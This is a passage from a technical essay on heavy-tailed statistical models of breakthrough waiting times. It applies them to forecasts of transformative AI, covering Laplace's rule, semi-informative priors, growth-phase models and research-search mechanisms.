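| 9 | 9% | 30 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 49 | 2% | 150 | 50 | 29 |
| 99 | 1% | 300 | 100 | 59 |

A forecaster who assumes Poisson waits and knows the rate would give the same answer in every row. One who assumes Pareto waits has to move the forecast date later by more than the time that has passed. At α = 1, each year without a breakthrough adds a year to the median remaining wait, so the forecast date moves two years later.

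The Lindy effect is the idea that things which have lasted longer will go on lasting longer. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces its first clear statement to Mandelbrot, who proposed that a person's collected works will on average continue for an equal additional amount. Ord points out that people conflate two incompatible versions. If the *expected* remaining time always equals the time so far, the lifespan follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2. If the *median* remaining time does, α is 1 and the expected remaining time is infinite. The looser claim, that remaining time grows with elapsed time, holds for any steadily falling hazard.

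For a breakthrough, the "lifespan" is how long the problem stays unsolved. The common rule of thumb that a problem open for 60 years will probably stay open for another 60 is therefore implicitly a Pareto forecast with α = 1.

### An unknown constant rate has the same effect

The hazard can fall even if research doesn't slow down. A forecaster who is sure that breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate, but unsure what that rate is, gets the same formula.

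Suppose the forecaster's beliefs about the rate λ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with shape α and a second parameter of 1. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−λ). For any given λ, the chance of waiting longer than t is e^(−λt). Averaging over the possible rates gives

∫ e^(−λt) × λ^(α−1)e^(−λ)/Γ(α) dλ = 1/(1 + t)^α

This is the shifted Pareto distribution above, with the gamma distribution's shape parameter as its tail exponent. After s years without a breakthrough, Bayes' rule multiplies the density of λ by e^(−λs), the probability of waiting that long at rate λ. Because this probability is smaller for high rates, beliefs shift towards low rates, and the new forecast is the conditional formula already given.

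Ord reaches a similar result from different beliefs about the rate. If the rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum K, the chance of still waiting after a long time t approaches 1/(Kt), a power law with α = 1. Ord's example is a radioactive atom of an unknown isotope. Its chance of decaying in the next minute never changes, but each minute it survives gives an observer more reason to think its half-life is long.

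Ord shows that if the hazard grows as time to the power β, with an unknown multiplier, the tail is still a power law, with α = β + 1. A research field could therefore be getting steadily better at its problem and still have a heavy-tailed forecast. The heavy tail disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as the risk of death does in old age. The effect also weakens if the forecaster can rule out rates close to zero. Someone who is certain that the chance of success is at least 1% a year will never expect a median remaining wait of more than 69 years, however long the field has gone without a breakthrough.

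For a single wait, then, the predictions are the same whether the heavy tail comes from the waits themselves or from the forecaster's uncertainty about a constant rate. Over several waits, the predictions differ. Suppose α = 1 and a breakthrough arrives after 99 years. If the waits themselves are Pareto, a new wait begins and the hazard jumps from 1% a year back to 100% a year. If the rate is constant but unknown, the long wait is still strong evidence that the rate is low, so one breakthrough raises the estimated rate only from 1% to 2% a year.

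A forecast of the next wait can have a heavy tail because the rate of breakthroughs is uncertain or because the waits themselves are heavy-tailed. A longer list of past breakthroughs thins the tail in the first case but not in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires many measured waits, which a forecaster of unprecedented events doesn't have.

### Laplace's rule and its dependence on the clock

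The oldest method for such cases is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in T trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). The rule follows from treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. With no successes, the hazard is 1/(T + 2), which falls as failures accumulate.

Forecasts from Laplace's rule depend on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the same decade into shorter trials brings the answer closer to one half, though the evidence is the same. The seismologists disagree because assuming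 that all probabilities are equally likely for a year is different from assuming it for a decade.

Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a Poisson process and start from beliefs about its rate that don't depend on the unit of time, with density proportional to 1/λ. When the observation period starts at the first known event, the chance of no further event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

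where T is the length of the period and S the number of events in it, leaving out the first. If only one event is known, or none, they set the exponent to 1. It is the same Pareto formula again, with the number of observed events as the tail exponent.

Their worked example is earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, as seen from 2022. Using only the most recent one, seven years earlier, they find a 52% chance of another by 2030. Using the last three gives 62%, and using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906, gives 56%. The amount of data has little effect on this near-term forecast but a large effect on the chance of a very long wait. By the same formula, the chance of a century without another such earthquake is about 1 in 15 with one known earthquake, 1 in 87 with three and 1 in 3,000 with fourteen. Forecasts of transformative AI are in the same position as the one-earthquake forecast,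 or a worse one, because the event has no precedent.

### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and has learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived. He deliberately leaves out all evidence about what AI systems can do.

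With one trial a year and 64 failures by 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because the rule starts out far too optimistic. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Because the rule started with such high odds, its forecast is still too high after 64 failures.

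The repair is to choose the starting point from experience. If the first trial has probability 1/N, and n trials have failed, the chance of success on the next is

1/(N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the initial estimate. Davidson looked at how long ambitious scientific fields took to reach their goals, how often technology has transformed society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures stayed open. None of these comparisons is close, and Davidson calls the arguments from them fairly weak. These arguments suggest a first-year probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

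With v = 1, the chance that the wait exceeds n years is 1/(1 + n/299), which is a Pareto wait with α = 1 and a scale of 299 years instead of one. Because 64 years is short on this scale, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is then 4%. Failure so far is a good argument against extreme optimism, but a forecaster who puts the chance by 2036 at 1% must have believed from the start that AGI would be very hard.

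More generally, v acts as the tail exponent. As v grows without limit, the hazard becomes constant regardless of past failures. Davidson finds this unreasonable because 10,000 years of failure should lower the estimated chance of success in the next year. With v = 0.1 and a starting yearly chance of 1/100, fifty failures would cut the chance to 1/600, which seems too large a drop. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. The choice within this range makes little difference before 2036 but a large difference later. Starting from 1/300, the chance of waiting more than 10,000 years is 3% with v = 1 and 12% with v = 0.5.

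Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort in a growing field. When Davidson counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 doubles to 8%. With trials based on computing power, it reaches 15%. The chance of success per trial still falls with each failure, but trials now come faster. Averaging over these definitions and giving some weight to AGI being impossible, he reaches an overall estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

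Growth in effort can't continue forever, and the tail gets even heavier when it stops. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. After that, each further 1% increase in accumulated work takes longer than the last, and there is a 41% chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years.

An earlier working paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for a related date, when it becomes clear how much more progress AGI requires. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution favours strategies that pay off soon, compared with a less skewed distribution that has the same median. With α = 1 and a median of 70 years, the chance of arrival within a decade is 12.5%. With a bell curve that has the same median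 and a standard deviation of 25 years, it is below 1%. For a fixed median, heavy-tailed waits make both very early and very late arrival more likely. Early arrival looks unlikely in Davidson's report because the starting probability is low.

### Two past growth phases: Erdil's calculation

Ege Erdil's "Phase transitions and AGI", an essay for a contest on Metaculus, shows how much can depend on whether waits are exponential or Pareto. It uses the economist Robin Hanson's division of human history into phases of exponential growth. World product, the economy's total output relative to what a person needs to subsist, doubled roughly every 100,000 years among foragers, 1,000 years among farmers and 10 years in the industrial phase. For the present, Erdil uses a doubling time of 20 years. A technology that starts another, faster phase would be transformative by definition.

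The phases differ greatly in years but are similar in doublings. The foraging phase lasted 8.9 doublings, the farming phase lasted 7.5, and the industrial phase has lasted about 10 so far. Erdil therefore treats the number of doublings in a phase, D, as the wait, and asks how many remain in the industrial phase.

In the first version D is exponential with an unknown rate per doubling. Erdil starts from the same neutral beliefs about the rate as in the work with Sevilla. Each completed phase adds 1 to the exponent of the forecast, and every phase, complete or not, adds its length to the time observed. The total is 8.9 + 7.5 + 10 = 26.4 doublings, with two completed phases, so

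P(more than t further doublings) = (26.4/(26.4 + t))²

This equals one half at t = 26.4 × (√2 − 1), which is about 11 doublings, or roughly 220 years at 20 years per doubling.

In the second version D + 1 follows a Pareto distribution with an unknown α. The logarithm of a Pareto quantity is exponential, so the same steps apply with ln(1 + D) in place of D. The three logarithms are 2.29, 2.14 and 2.40, which add up to 6.83, and

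P(more than t further doublings) = (6.83/(6.83 + ln((11 + t)/11)))²

At the median, the logarithm now equals 2.83, so 11 + t is about 17 times 11. That makes t about 175 doublings, or 3,500 years. With the same three numbers, the Pareto version puts the median sixteen times as far away.

The table compares both versions with a simpler one, which Erdil also mentions, where the phase has a known 10% hazard per doubling.

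| | Known 10% hazard | Exponential, unknown rate | Pareto, unknown α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 2 doublings (40 years) | 18% | 14% | 5% |
| Chance within 5 doublings (100 years) | 39% | 29% | 10% |
| Median further doublings | 7 | 11 | 175 |
| Median in years | 140 | 220 | 3,500 |
| 90th percentile, doublings | 23 | 57 | 29 million |

The Pareto column gives later dates at every point, including the early ones. Heavy-tailed waits clearly delay a forecast in this situation, because the wait is already long and the hazard has already fallen. The middle column also has a heavy tail, because the rate is uncertain, but that tail follows a power law with exponent 2. The Pareto tail falls more slowly than any power law, because the forecaster can't rule out an α close to zero.

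Erdil preferred the exponential version and used it for the essay's forecasts. The number of doublings is a logarithm of economic output, so a heavy tail in doublings means an implausibly heavy one in output. Erdil questions whether 9,000 doublings in a single phase are physically possible. By the formula above, the Pareto version gives a 25% chance of exceeding that figure, which is growth by a factor with more than 2,700 digits. This is a good argument against the far tail but a weaker one against the median, because a forecaster could cut the distribution off at some physical limit and still expect many more doublings than the exponential version does.

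The "+1" is a better reason to distrust the figure of 175. It sets the unit of the wait at one doubling, so phases of 7.5, 8.9 and more than 10 doublings all count as unusually long, and the model can fit them only with a very small α. If the unit is 10 doublings instead, so that D + 10 follows the Pareto distribution, the same calculation gives a median of 24 further doublings, or about 475 years. Nothing in the history of the world economy favours a unit of 1 over a unit of 10. The difference between 220 and 3,500 years therefore comes partly from the heavy tail and partly from an arbitrary constant.

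Two completed phases are also a very small sample, as Erdil acknowledges. The foraging phase is the more doubtful one, because estimates of its length could be wrong by a factor of ten. Leaving it out raises the exponential median from 11 to 17.5 doublings and the Pareto median from 175 to about 1,000. Some readers would object to counting phases at all, because if the industrial revolution was the latest stretch of one smoothly accelerating trend, history contains no completed waits. Erdil replies in part that transitions have happened quickly compared with the phases before them, and that signs of one may not appear until half a doubling beforehand. On that view, ordinary growth today is weak evidence about whether a transition is near.

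The choice of tail also determines how much other evidence a forecaster needs to give a transition within two doublings even odds. Under the exponential version, the chance starts at 14%, so the evidence must be about six times as likely if a transition is near as if it is not. Erdil thought that AI research had so far provided nothing that strong. Under the Pareto version, the evidence must be about 20 times as likely. Someone with detailed evidence about AI could meet either standard, and then the waits of the distant past would matter much less.

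### Counting insights

A third model puts the heavy tail in the amount of progress needed. The Median Group compiled a list of major insights in the history of AI and asked what fraction of the required insights have already been found. According to a review by Epoch AI, a research institute, users can enter their own beliefs about that fraction or adopt a Pareto distribution. The model assumes that insights continue to arrive at a constant pace. The Median Group estimated this pace by fitting a straight line to discoveries since 1945 that it judged at least as important as the LSTM, a neural-network design for processing sequences.

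The steady pace carries the tail over from insights to years. If n insights have been found so far, and the number needed exceeds n by a Pareto-distributed factor, then

P(more than x insights needed) = (n/x)^α

If insights have come at a constant pace since 1945, the number found is proportional to the years elapsed. After s years without the breakthrough, the chance of waiting at least t more is therefore (s/(s + t))^α. The Lindy effect reappears, even though the insights are all the same size and none takes unusually long to find.

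A small α gives very late arrival dates. With α = 0.25 and 77 years elapsed by 2022, the formula gives a 7% chance of arrival by 2050 and a 16% chance by 2100, with a median arrival date near 3180. Epoch AI reports similar figures for the Median Group's model.

Epoch AI singles out the model's assumption of linear progress as doubtful. The model is too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first, since the pace will then slow, and too pessimistic if the growth of research speeds up discovery. The result also depends heavily on the number of insights assumed necessary and on the parameters of the Pareto distribution.

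### How the models compared in 2022

Epoch AI compared these forecasts in a review that used figures from late 2022, interpolating some of the values from fitted curves. Its staff also weighted each model by how much they trusted its assumptions and method. The last row of the table is a contrasting model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computation needed for transformative AI from comparisons with brains and evolution, and then estimated when that much computation would become affordable.

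| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |

The figures for phase transitions are close to those from Erdil's exponential version. The Pareto version would have given about 1% by 2030 and 8% by 2100. So the heavy tails in this table come mostly from uncertainty about rates and requirements, and hardly at all from a belief that waits between breakthroughs follow a Pareto distribution.

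The first three models differ from Cotra's far more in 2050 and 2100 than in 2030. Epoch AI attributes the gap to the three models' much heavier tails, and suggests that these correspond to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen. The tails also dominate any average. A weighted combination of all the models that Epoch AI reviewed gave a median of 2089 but reached a 90% chance of arrival only in 3022. The human forecasters in the same review gave much earlier medians, 2039 on Metaculus and 2043 for the Samotsvety team.

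These numbers are now of historical interest. The semi-informative priors excluded, by design, what AI systems could do, and the phase model used only economic history. Forecasters in the other tradition estimate how much computation AGI requires. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach back to Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction. Some of these forecasters also model how AI speeds up its own development.

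## Why might research produce heavy-tailed breakthroughs at all?

The heavy tails in Epoch AI's comparison come mostly from forecasters' uncertainty. Economists and physicists have proposed several ways that research itself could produce heavy-tailed breakthroughs. Researchers may keep the best of many ideas, combine old technologies into new ones, set off cascades of further advances, or stay stuck on one design until they find a way to another.

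For technologies that improve exponentially, a Lévy flight requires jumps that are heavy-tailed in the logarithm of capability, not just in raw performance.

### Keeping the best of many ideas

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, treats research as sampling. Researchers draw ideas for making a product at random from a distribution of quality, and producers use only the best idea so far, so a new idea matters only if it is a record. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), sets out the puzzle behind the model. The number of patents had stayed roughly flat even though the number of American industrial researchers had grown dramatically and productivity had kept rising.

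The frequency of records doesn't depend on the distribution of quality. Each of the first I ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the I-th idea is a record with probability 1/I. Adding up these probabilities gives about ln I + 0.58 records among the first I ideas, or 7.5 in the first thousand and 14.4 in the first million.

The size of records does depend on the distribution. If quality is Pareto with a smallest value of 1, an idea exceeds x with probability x^(−α). The best of n ideas should be near the level that one idea in n exceeds, which is n^(1/α). Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives the randomness around this level. For large n,

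best of n ideas ≈ (n/ε)^(1/α)

where ε is exponentially distributed with mean 1. In raw quality, the best idea has a heavy tail with the same α as a single idea.

The logarithm behaves differently. If the current best is x, the chance that the next record is more than y times as good is

P(Q > yx, given Q > x) = (yx)^(−α) / x^(−α) = y^(−α)

Because x cancels, the ratio between successive records is Pareto at every stage of a field's development. Kortum proves that no other distribution has this property. The logarithm of a Pareto ratio is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α, so the jumps in the logarithm are not heavy-tailed. With α = 1.5, each record improves on the last by an average of 0.96 doublings. About 1 record in 32 is at least a tenfold improvement, and about 1 in 32,000 is at least a thousandfold improvement.

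Suppose growing research effort makes the total number of ideas rise at rate g. Then ln I rises by g each year, so records arrive at rate g, and each adds 1/α to the logarithm on average:

average growth rate of quality = g/α

If ideas accumulate at 4% a year and α is 1.5, then on average each product gets a new record every 25 years and improves by 2.7% a year. Across many products the randomness averages out, so heavy-tailed ideas produce steady exponential growth.

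If research effort stays constant, records become rarer and growth fades. *Innovation as a search process*, a short derivation of the model, shows one way to avoid this. If researchers learn to aim higher, so that even the worst new idea keeps pace with the current best, a constant number of researchers produces records at a constant rate. The jumps in the logarithm of the best idea's value are still exponentially distributed.

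The α that fits the economy may also be far above 1.5. In the model, 1/α is the percentage by which productivity rises when the stock of past research grows by 1%. According to Kortum, econometric estimates of this figure are generally below 0.1. That puts α above 10, where fewer than 1 record in 1,000 doubles quality. These estimates are indirect evidence, though, because they are based on productivity figures, not the sizes of individual inventions.

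Heavy tails in the logarithm would require a much more extreme distribution of ideas. Jones works through the log-Pareto case, in which the logarithm of quality is Pareto. With α = 1, a millionfold improvement is half as likely as a thousandfold one. A constant number of new ideas each year is enough to sustain exponential growth, but the shocks to growth have no finite mean. Jones regards this case as an illustration, not a realistic model, partly because it implies far more inequality between firms than exists.

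### What search implies for arrival dates

In a Lévy flight, a giant jump is a permanent gain and progress continues from the new level at the old pace, whereas in the search model a giant record makes the next one harder to achieve. After a tenfold improvement with α = 1.5, each new idea is 32 times less likely to beat the best. Research growing at 4% a year takes 86 years to make up for this, the same time the 2.7% trend takes to produce a tenfold improvement. The breakthrough therefore brings later progress forward without raising the long-run trend.

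A capability arrives with the first idea that is good enough for it. If each idea has a probability p of being good enough, the number of ideas needed is close to ε/p. With one idea at time zero and growth at rate g from then on, the arrival time is

T = (ln(1/p) + ln ε) / g

The standard deviation of ln ε is 1.28, so the standard deviation of the arrival date is 1.28/g, which is 32 years if ideas accumulate at 4% a year and about 3 years at 40%. For a given growth rate, it is the same for all distant targets, whether ideas are heavy-tailed or thin-tailed. Uncertainty about p can matter more, since at 4% growth a tenfold error in p moves the date by 58 years.

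The tail of the idea distribution determines how fast p falls as the required quality rises. With α = 1.5, doubling the required quality divides p by 2.8 and delays arrival by 26 years at 4% growth. If ideas were exponentially distributed, the same doubling would square p, which roughly doubles the waiting time. In this model, heavy-tailed ideas make ambitious targets reachable much sooner, but they don't produce the wide spread of dates that heavy-tailed jumps do.

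Search can also produce heavy-tailed waits. After K ideas, the chance that the next M include no record is the chance that the best of all K + M is among the first K:

P(no record in the next M ideas) = K/(K + M)

This is the Lindy formula with α = 1, and it holds even if the ideas have thin tails. But if research grows exponentially, K + M equals Ke^(gt) after t years, and the formula becomes e^(−gt). The wait for the next record is then memoryless in years, although it is still heavy-tailed in the number of ideas.

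### Building new technologies from old ones

Ideas are often combinations of earlier ideas, as the economists Paul Romer and Martin Weitzman emphasised in the 1990s. In Weitzman's growth model, as Jones summarises it, possible combinations multiply so quickly that the only limit on growth is people's capacity to process them.

Jones adds combinations of ingredients to Kortum's search model. With N ingredients, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are 2^N possible recipes: 1,024 for 10 ingredients and over a million for 20. If the quality of each recipe is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of K recipes has a quality of about ln K, which is 0.69N when K = 2^N. So if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the quality of the best recipe does too, even though the distribution of quality has no heavy tail.

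Progress in this model becomes smoother as a field matures. Each record beats the previous one by 1 unit on average. With 10 ingredients the best recipe is worth about 7 units, so a new record improves on it by about 14%. With 100 ingredients the improvement is 1.4%, and with 1,000 it is only 0.14%. The date when a capability arrives also becomes more predictable relative to the number of ingredients it requires. If we set 2^N equal to ε/p, the number of ingredients needed for a given capability has a standard deviation of only 1.9, whether the typical requirement is 50 ingredients or 500.

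If recipe quality is Pareto instead, the quality of the best recipe grows as 2^(N/α), and growth becomes explosive when N grows exponentially. But each new record still raises the logarithm of the best quality by an exponentially distributed amount, so combination makes records arrive faster without making these log increases heavy-tailed.

This result depends on recipes being independent. A new ingredient such as the transistor can improve thousands of recipes at once, which might bring back large jumps. Jones leaves correlated recipes to later work but expects the results to hold if the correlation fades quickly. Another objection is that nobody could evaluate 2^N recipes. Jones replies that researchers may be able to discard most bad ones at a glance, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves.

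Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, count inventions instead of measuring their quality. If any two inventions can combine, the number of inventions N grows at a rate proportional to N² and reaches infinity at a finite date. Old inventions may lose their usefulness, however. Suppose each new invention draws on k earlier ones, and an invention's influence falls as the power −γ of the number of inventions made since. Then

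dN/dt ∝ N^(k(1−γ))

and growth is explosive only if k(1 − γ) is above 1. For pairs, γ must be below one half. If influence fades exponentially instead, growth looks explosive at first but ends up linear, because inventors can draw only on a limited set of recent inventions. Fitting the simplest version to American patents gave an explosion date of 2027, although Solé and colleagues warn that it is hard to decide which years to fit.

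The equation gives a single date. For a spread of dates, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, let every subset of existing items produce a new item at random. In their example, which starts with 10 items, the first new item takes about 10 units of time on average. Once there are 500 items, the average wait is 0.007 units. The path has the shape of a hockey stick, with a long quiet period and then an explosion, which occurs after 241.7 units on average. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 28. (They print 12.3, but the first two waits alone contribute more than that.)

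A long quiet period followed by a sudden take-off is therefore not evidence of heavy tails. This model produces that pattern even though each step adds only one item, every wait is exponential, and the date of the explosion varies by only about 12% of its mean. The forecast changes more if items can also disappear, because the process may then die out before it takes off.

### Advances that trigger other advances

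Vieira, Gama and Anteneodo (2026), in *Technological progress and innovation cascades in Watts-Strogatz networks*, simulate 1,024 agents, such as firms or universities, each with its own technological level. A Watts–Strogatz network starts as a ring in which every agent has links to its k nearest neighbours. With probability p, each link then moves to a randomly chosen agent, which creates some long-range connections. The update rule has three steps:

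1. An agent chosen at random raises its level by an exponentially distributed amount.
2. Any neighbour that is behind by at least C, the cost of adoption, copies the new level.
3. The neighbours of each adopter make the same comparison, and this continues until nobody else adopts.

The avalanche size is the number of agents whose level rises. Suppose C is 3 and an agent moves from level 5 to 6.2. A neighbour at level 3 copies it, while a neighbour at level 4 does not. If the avalanche stops there, its size is 2 and the total advance is 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4.

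Vieira and colleagues do not report how avalanche sizes are distributed, so their results give no evidence of a power law. They measure the ratio of the average total advance to the average avalanche size, and find the adoption cost that maximises this ratio. Long-range links lower the maximum ratio when agents have 2 neighbours on average and raise it when they have 6.

The evidence for a power law comes from the model they extend. In *Modelling diffusion of innovations in a social network*, Guardiola, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues simulated 100 million avalanches on a ring. When the cost of adoption was six times the average spontaneous advance, avalanche sizes followed a power law with α = 0.72, up to the limit set by population size. Almost every avalanche involved the whole population at very low costs and only a single agent at very high costs.

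But these are avalanches of adoption, in which agents copy a level that another agent has already reached. An avalanche therefore never raises the highest level, which increases only through the exponential steps. The heavy tail doesn't affect when a capability first exists, but it could matter for transformative AI, which is defined by its economic effects and so depends on how widely people use it.

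Vieira and colleagues give the example of a cascade from the transistor to integrated circuits, microprocessors, personal computers and the internet. Each of these made something new possible, which the copying rule leaves out. A branching process captures this effect better. Suppose each advance triggers m further advances on average. At exactly m = 1, the number of advances in a cascade has a power-law tail with α = 0.5, a standard result. If each advance is a similar percentage improvement, the total gain in the logarithm of capability has the same tail, as a Lévy flight requires.

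Cascades produce a power law over a wide range of sizes only if m is very close to 1. If the number of advances that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the power law gives way to an exponential decline beyond roughly 190 advances at m = 0.9, and beyond about 5 at m = 0.5. If m is above 1, some cascades never stop. In *Self-organized evolution in socio-economic environments*, Arenas, Díaz-Guilera and colleagues describe their simulated population as organising itself to progress as fast as possible for a given cost. However, the modellers choose that cost, and power laws appear only at intermediate values, so the simulation doesn't explain why m would be close to 1 in real research.

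A cascade also has to finish quickly, relative to the forecast period, to act as one giant jump. The sequence from transistor to internet took decades, so a forecaster looking ten years ahead would have seen a cluster of separate advances.

### Moving between stable designs

In a rugged landscape, many designs are local optima, meaning that no single small change improves them. Rizzo, Lee and Kertész (2026), in *Adjacent Possible Innovation Dynamics on Local Optima Networks*, generate a grid of a million possible designs and score each from 0 to 100. One of their landscapes has 47,272 local optima.

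To find the routes between local optima, Rizzo and colleagues start from each one and try 200 random changes of limited size. They improve each result in small steps until it reaches a local optimum, and record which one. The share of changes that end at each optimum becomes the probability that an innovator moves to that stable design from the starting one. They then follow innovators for 200,000 moves, with 50 walks on each of 20 landscapes.

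Most moves lead back to familiar designs. Better designs tend to be reachable through small improvements from more starting points, although the correlation is weak. Local optima also form clusters with few exits. After entering a new cluster, an innovator finds many new designs in quick succession, then finds none for a long time. In a representative walk, the waits between new designs have a tail exponent of α = 0.84. Across the settings, α ranges from 0.49 to 0.92. The heaviest tail (α = 0.49) occurs on the smoothest landscape, where hills are fewer, broader and harder to leave.

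The heavy tail is therefore in the waits. The sizes of improvements can't have one, because no design scores above 100. A newly found design may also be worse than the previous one, so Rizzo and colleagues measure how long it takes to find a different design, while a forecaster needs to know how long it takes to find a better one. They also count moves instead of years, so growing research effort would shorten the later waits in years, as it does in Kortum's model. They suggest adding a series of landscapes with rising ceilings to represent shifts such as film to digital photography, but the size of such a jump would then depend on the ceilings the modeller chose.

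### Telling the mechanisms apart in data

| Mechanism | Jumps in the logarithm of capability | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Search among Pareto ideas | Exponential | α = 1 in ideas; memoryless in years if research grows exponentially |
| Combination with thin-tailed quality | Shrink as the field matures | Shorten as ingredients accumulate faster |
| Branching cascades near m = 1 | Power law, α = 0.5, up to a cutoff | Not specified |
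| Local optima network | Bounded performance | α of about 0.5 to 0.9 in moves |

Raw performance is a poor basis for comparison, because jumps that are exponentially distributed in log performance look like a power law in raw performance. A forecaster should take logarithms and then check whether the largest jumps are still too large for an exponential distribution. If they are, simple search cannot explain them, and a near-critical cascade or log-Pareto ideas become more plausible.

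When research grows steadily, Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of records, while Jones's combinatorial model predicts a growing one. Jones considers the long-run rise in patents and academic publications more consistent with the combinatorial model.

Search also predicts a pause after an unusually large jump, while a Lévy flight predicts no change of pace. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports that, for products, 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows starting with an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total logarithmic gain on average, compared with the third that steady progress would give. This fits a pause but is weak evidence for one, because the windows start with years selected for their large gains. The following years would usually look slow even if every year's gain were independent.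 A better test would compare the years after very large jumps with the years after small ones.

Plain sampling, in which each idea is drawn independently, produces heavy-tailed waits between records, measured in attempts, whatever the distribution of ideas. So the heavy-tailed waits that Yin and Wang found, and explain with a model of radical and incremental advances, don't show that ideas themselves are heavy-tailed. Clustering of records is better evidence of how innovators search. Under plain sampling, the I-th attempt has a 1/I chance of being a record, however recently the last record came. On a rugged landscape, finding one new design makes it more likely that others will follow soon. If records arrive in tighter bursts than the 1/I rule implies, even after adjusting for changes in effort, innovators are probably exploring connected designs instead of drawing independent ideas.

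## How unequal are breakthroughs in size?

The size of a breakthrough has no natural unit. Researchers have measured it by how much money an invention earns, how many citations it attracts and how much it improves performance. Earnings have the heaviest tail, with α often below 1, and citations have a much thinner tail. Performance records contain a few enormous jumps, but nobody has a representative sample of them.

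### What inventions earn

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) use eight data sets in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*. For the largest, they collected survey and interview evidence on 772 German inventions whose owners had applied for German patents in 1977 and paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees to keep them in force until 1995. The other data sets cover American inventions patented in Germany, university licences, start-ups, newly floated companies and drugs.

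To estimate α, they ranked the inventions by value and plotted rank against value on logarithmic axes. A Pareto distribution gives a straight line with slope −α on such a plot. The last column below comes from lines fitted to roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample.

| Data | Observations | Share of value in the top 10% | α in the upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
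| American inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Licences at six universities, 1991–94 | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Venture-backed start-ups (two samples) | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
| High-technology companies after flotation | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s and early 1980s | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% | 1.22 and 1.36 |

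Only the drugs have an α above 1, the range in which a Pareto distribution has a finite mean. But for most of the samples, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether α is above or below 1. The standard error for a regression of this kind is about α√(2/n), where n is the number of observations in the tail. The German tail has 81 observations, which gives a standard error of 0.14 and a 95% range of about 0.6 to 1.1. The tail for the 1980s drugs has only 17, which gives a standard error of 0.47.

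Estimates based on patent renewals show less inequality. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* quotes figures from the economist Ariel Pakes, in which the top tenth of patents hold 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany. However, a renewal shows only that the patent was worth at least the fee, so renewals are a poor guide to how much the most valuable patents are worth.

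In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) conclude that even a large portfolio of projects carries substantial risk. They advise governments to judge a research programme by its few big successes, not by how many of its projects fail.

Much of the inequality in financial returns seems to arise after the technology already works. Scherer and colleagues followed 53 high-technology companies that had gone public in the mid-1980s and survived to the end of 1995. Companies seldom go public before they have at least one technically feasible product. Yet returns still became more unequal, with α for the top quarter falling from 1.25 at the end of 1987 to 0.72 eight years later, as share prices followed something close to a random walk. A $1,000 investment in the software company Adobe grew to $77,565, while the same investment in most of the other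 companies stayed far below that.

Ordinary project risk doesn't explain the pattern either. In a survey of 16 corporations by the economist Edwin Mansfield and his students, 57% of research projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return. Scherer and colleagues simulated projects that had the same profit potential and differed only in these three probabilities. The top tenth of projects earned just 24% of the profit. The potential profits themselves had to be very unequal to match the real data.

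A forecaster should therefore be reluctant to use these exponents for technical progress. An invention can earn a hundred times as much as an equally well-engineered one because its market is larger.

### Power law or lognormal?

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens when many independent factors multiply together, as they do when a company's value changes by a random percentage each month. The chance of exceeding x is

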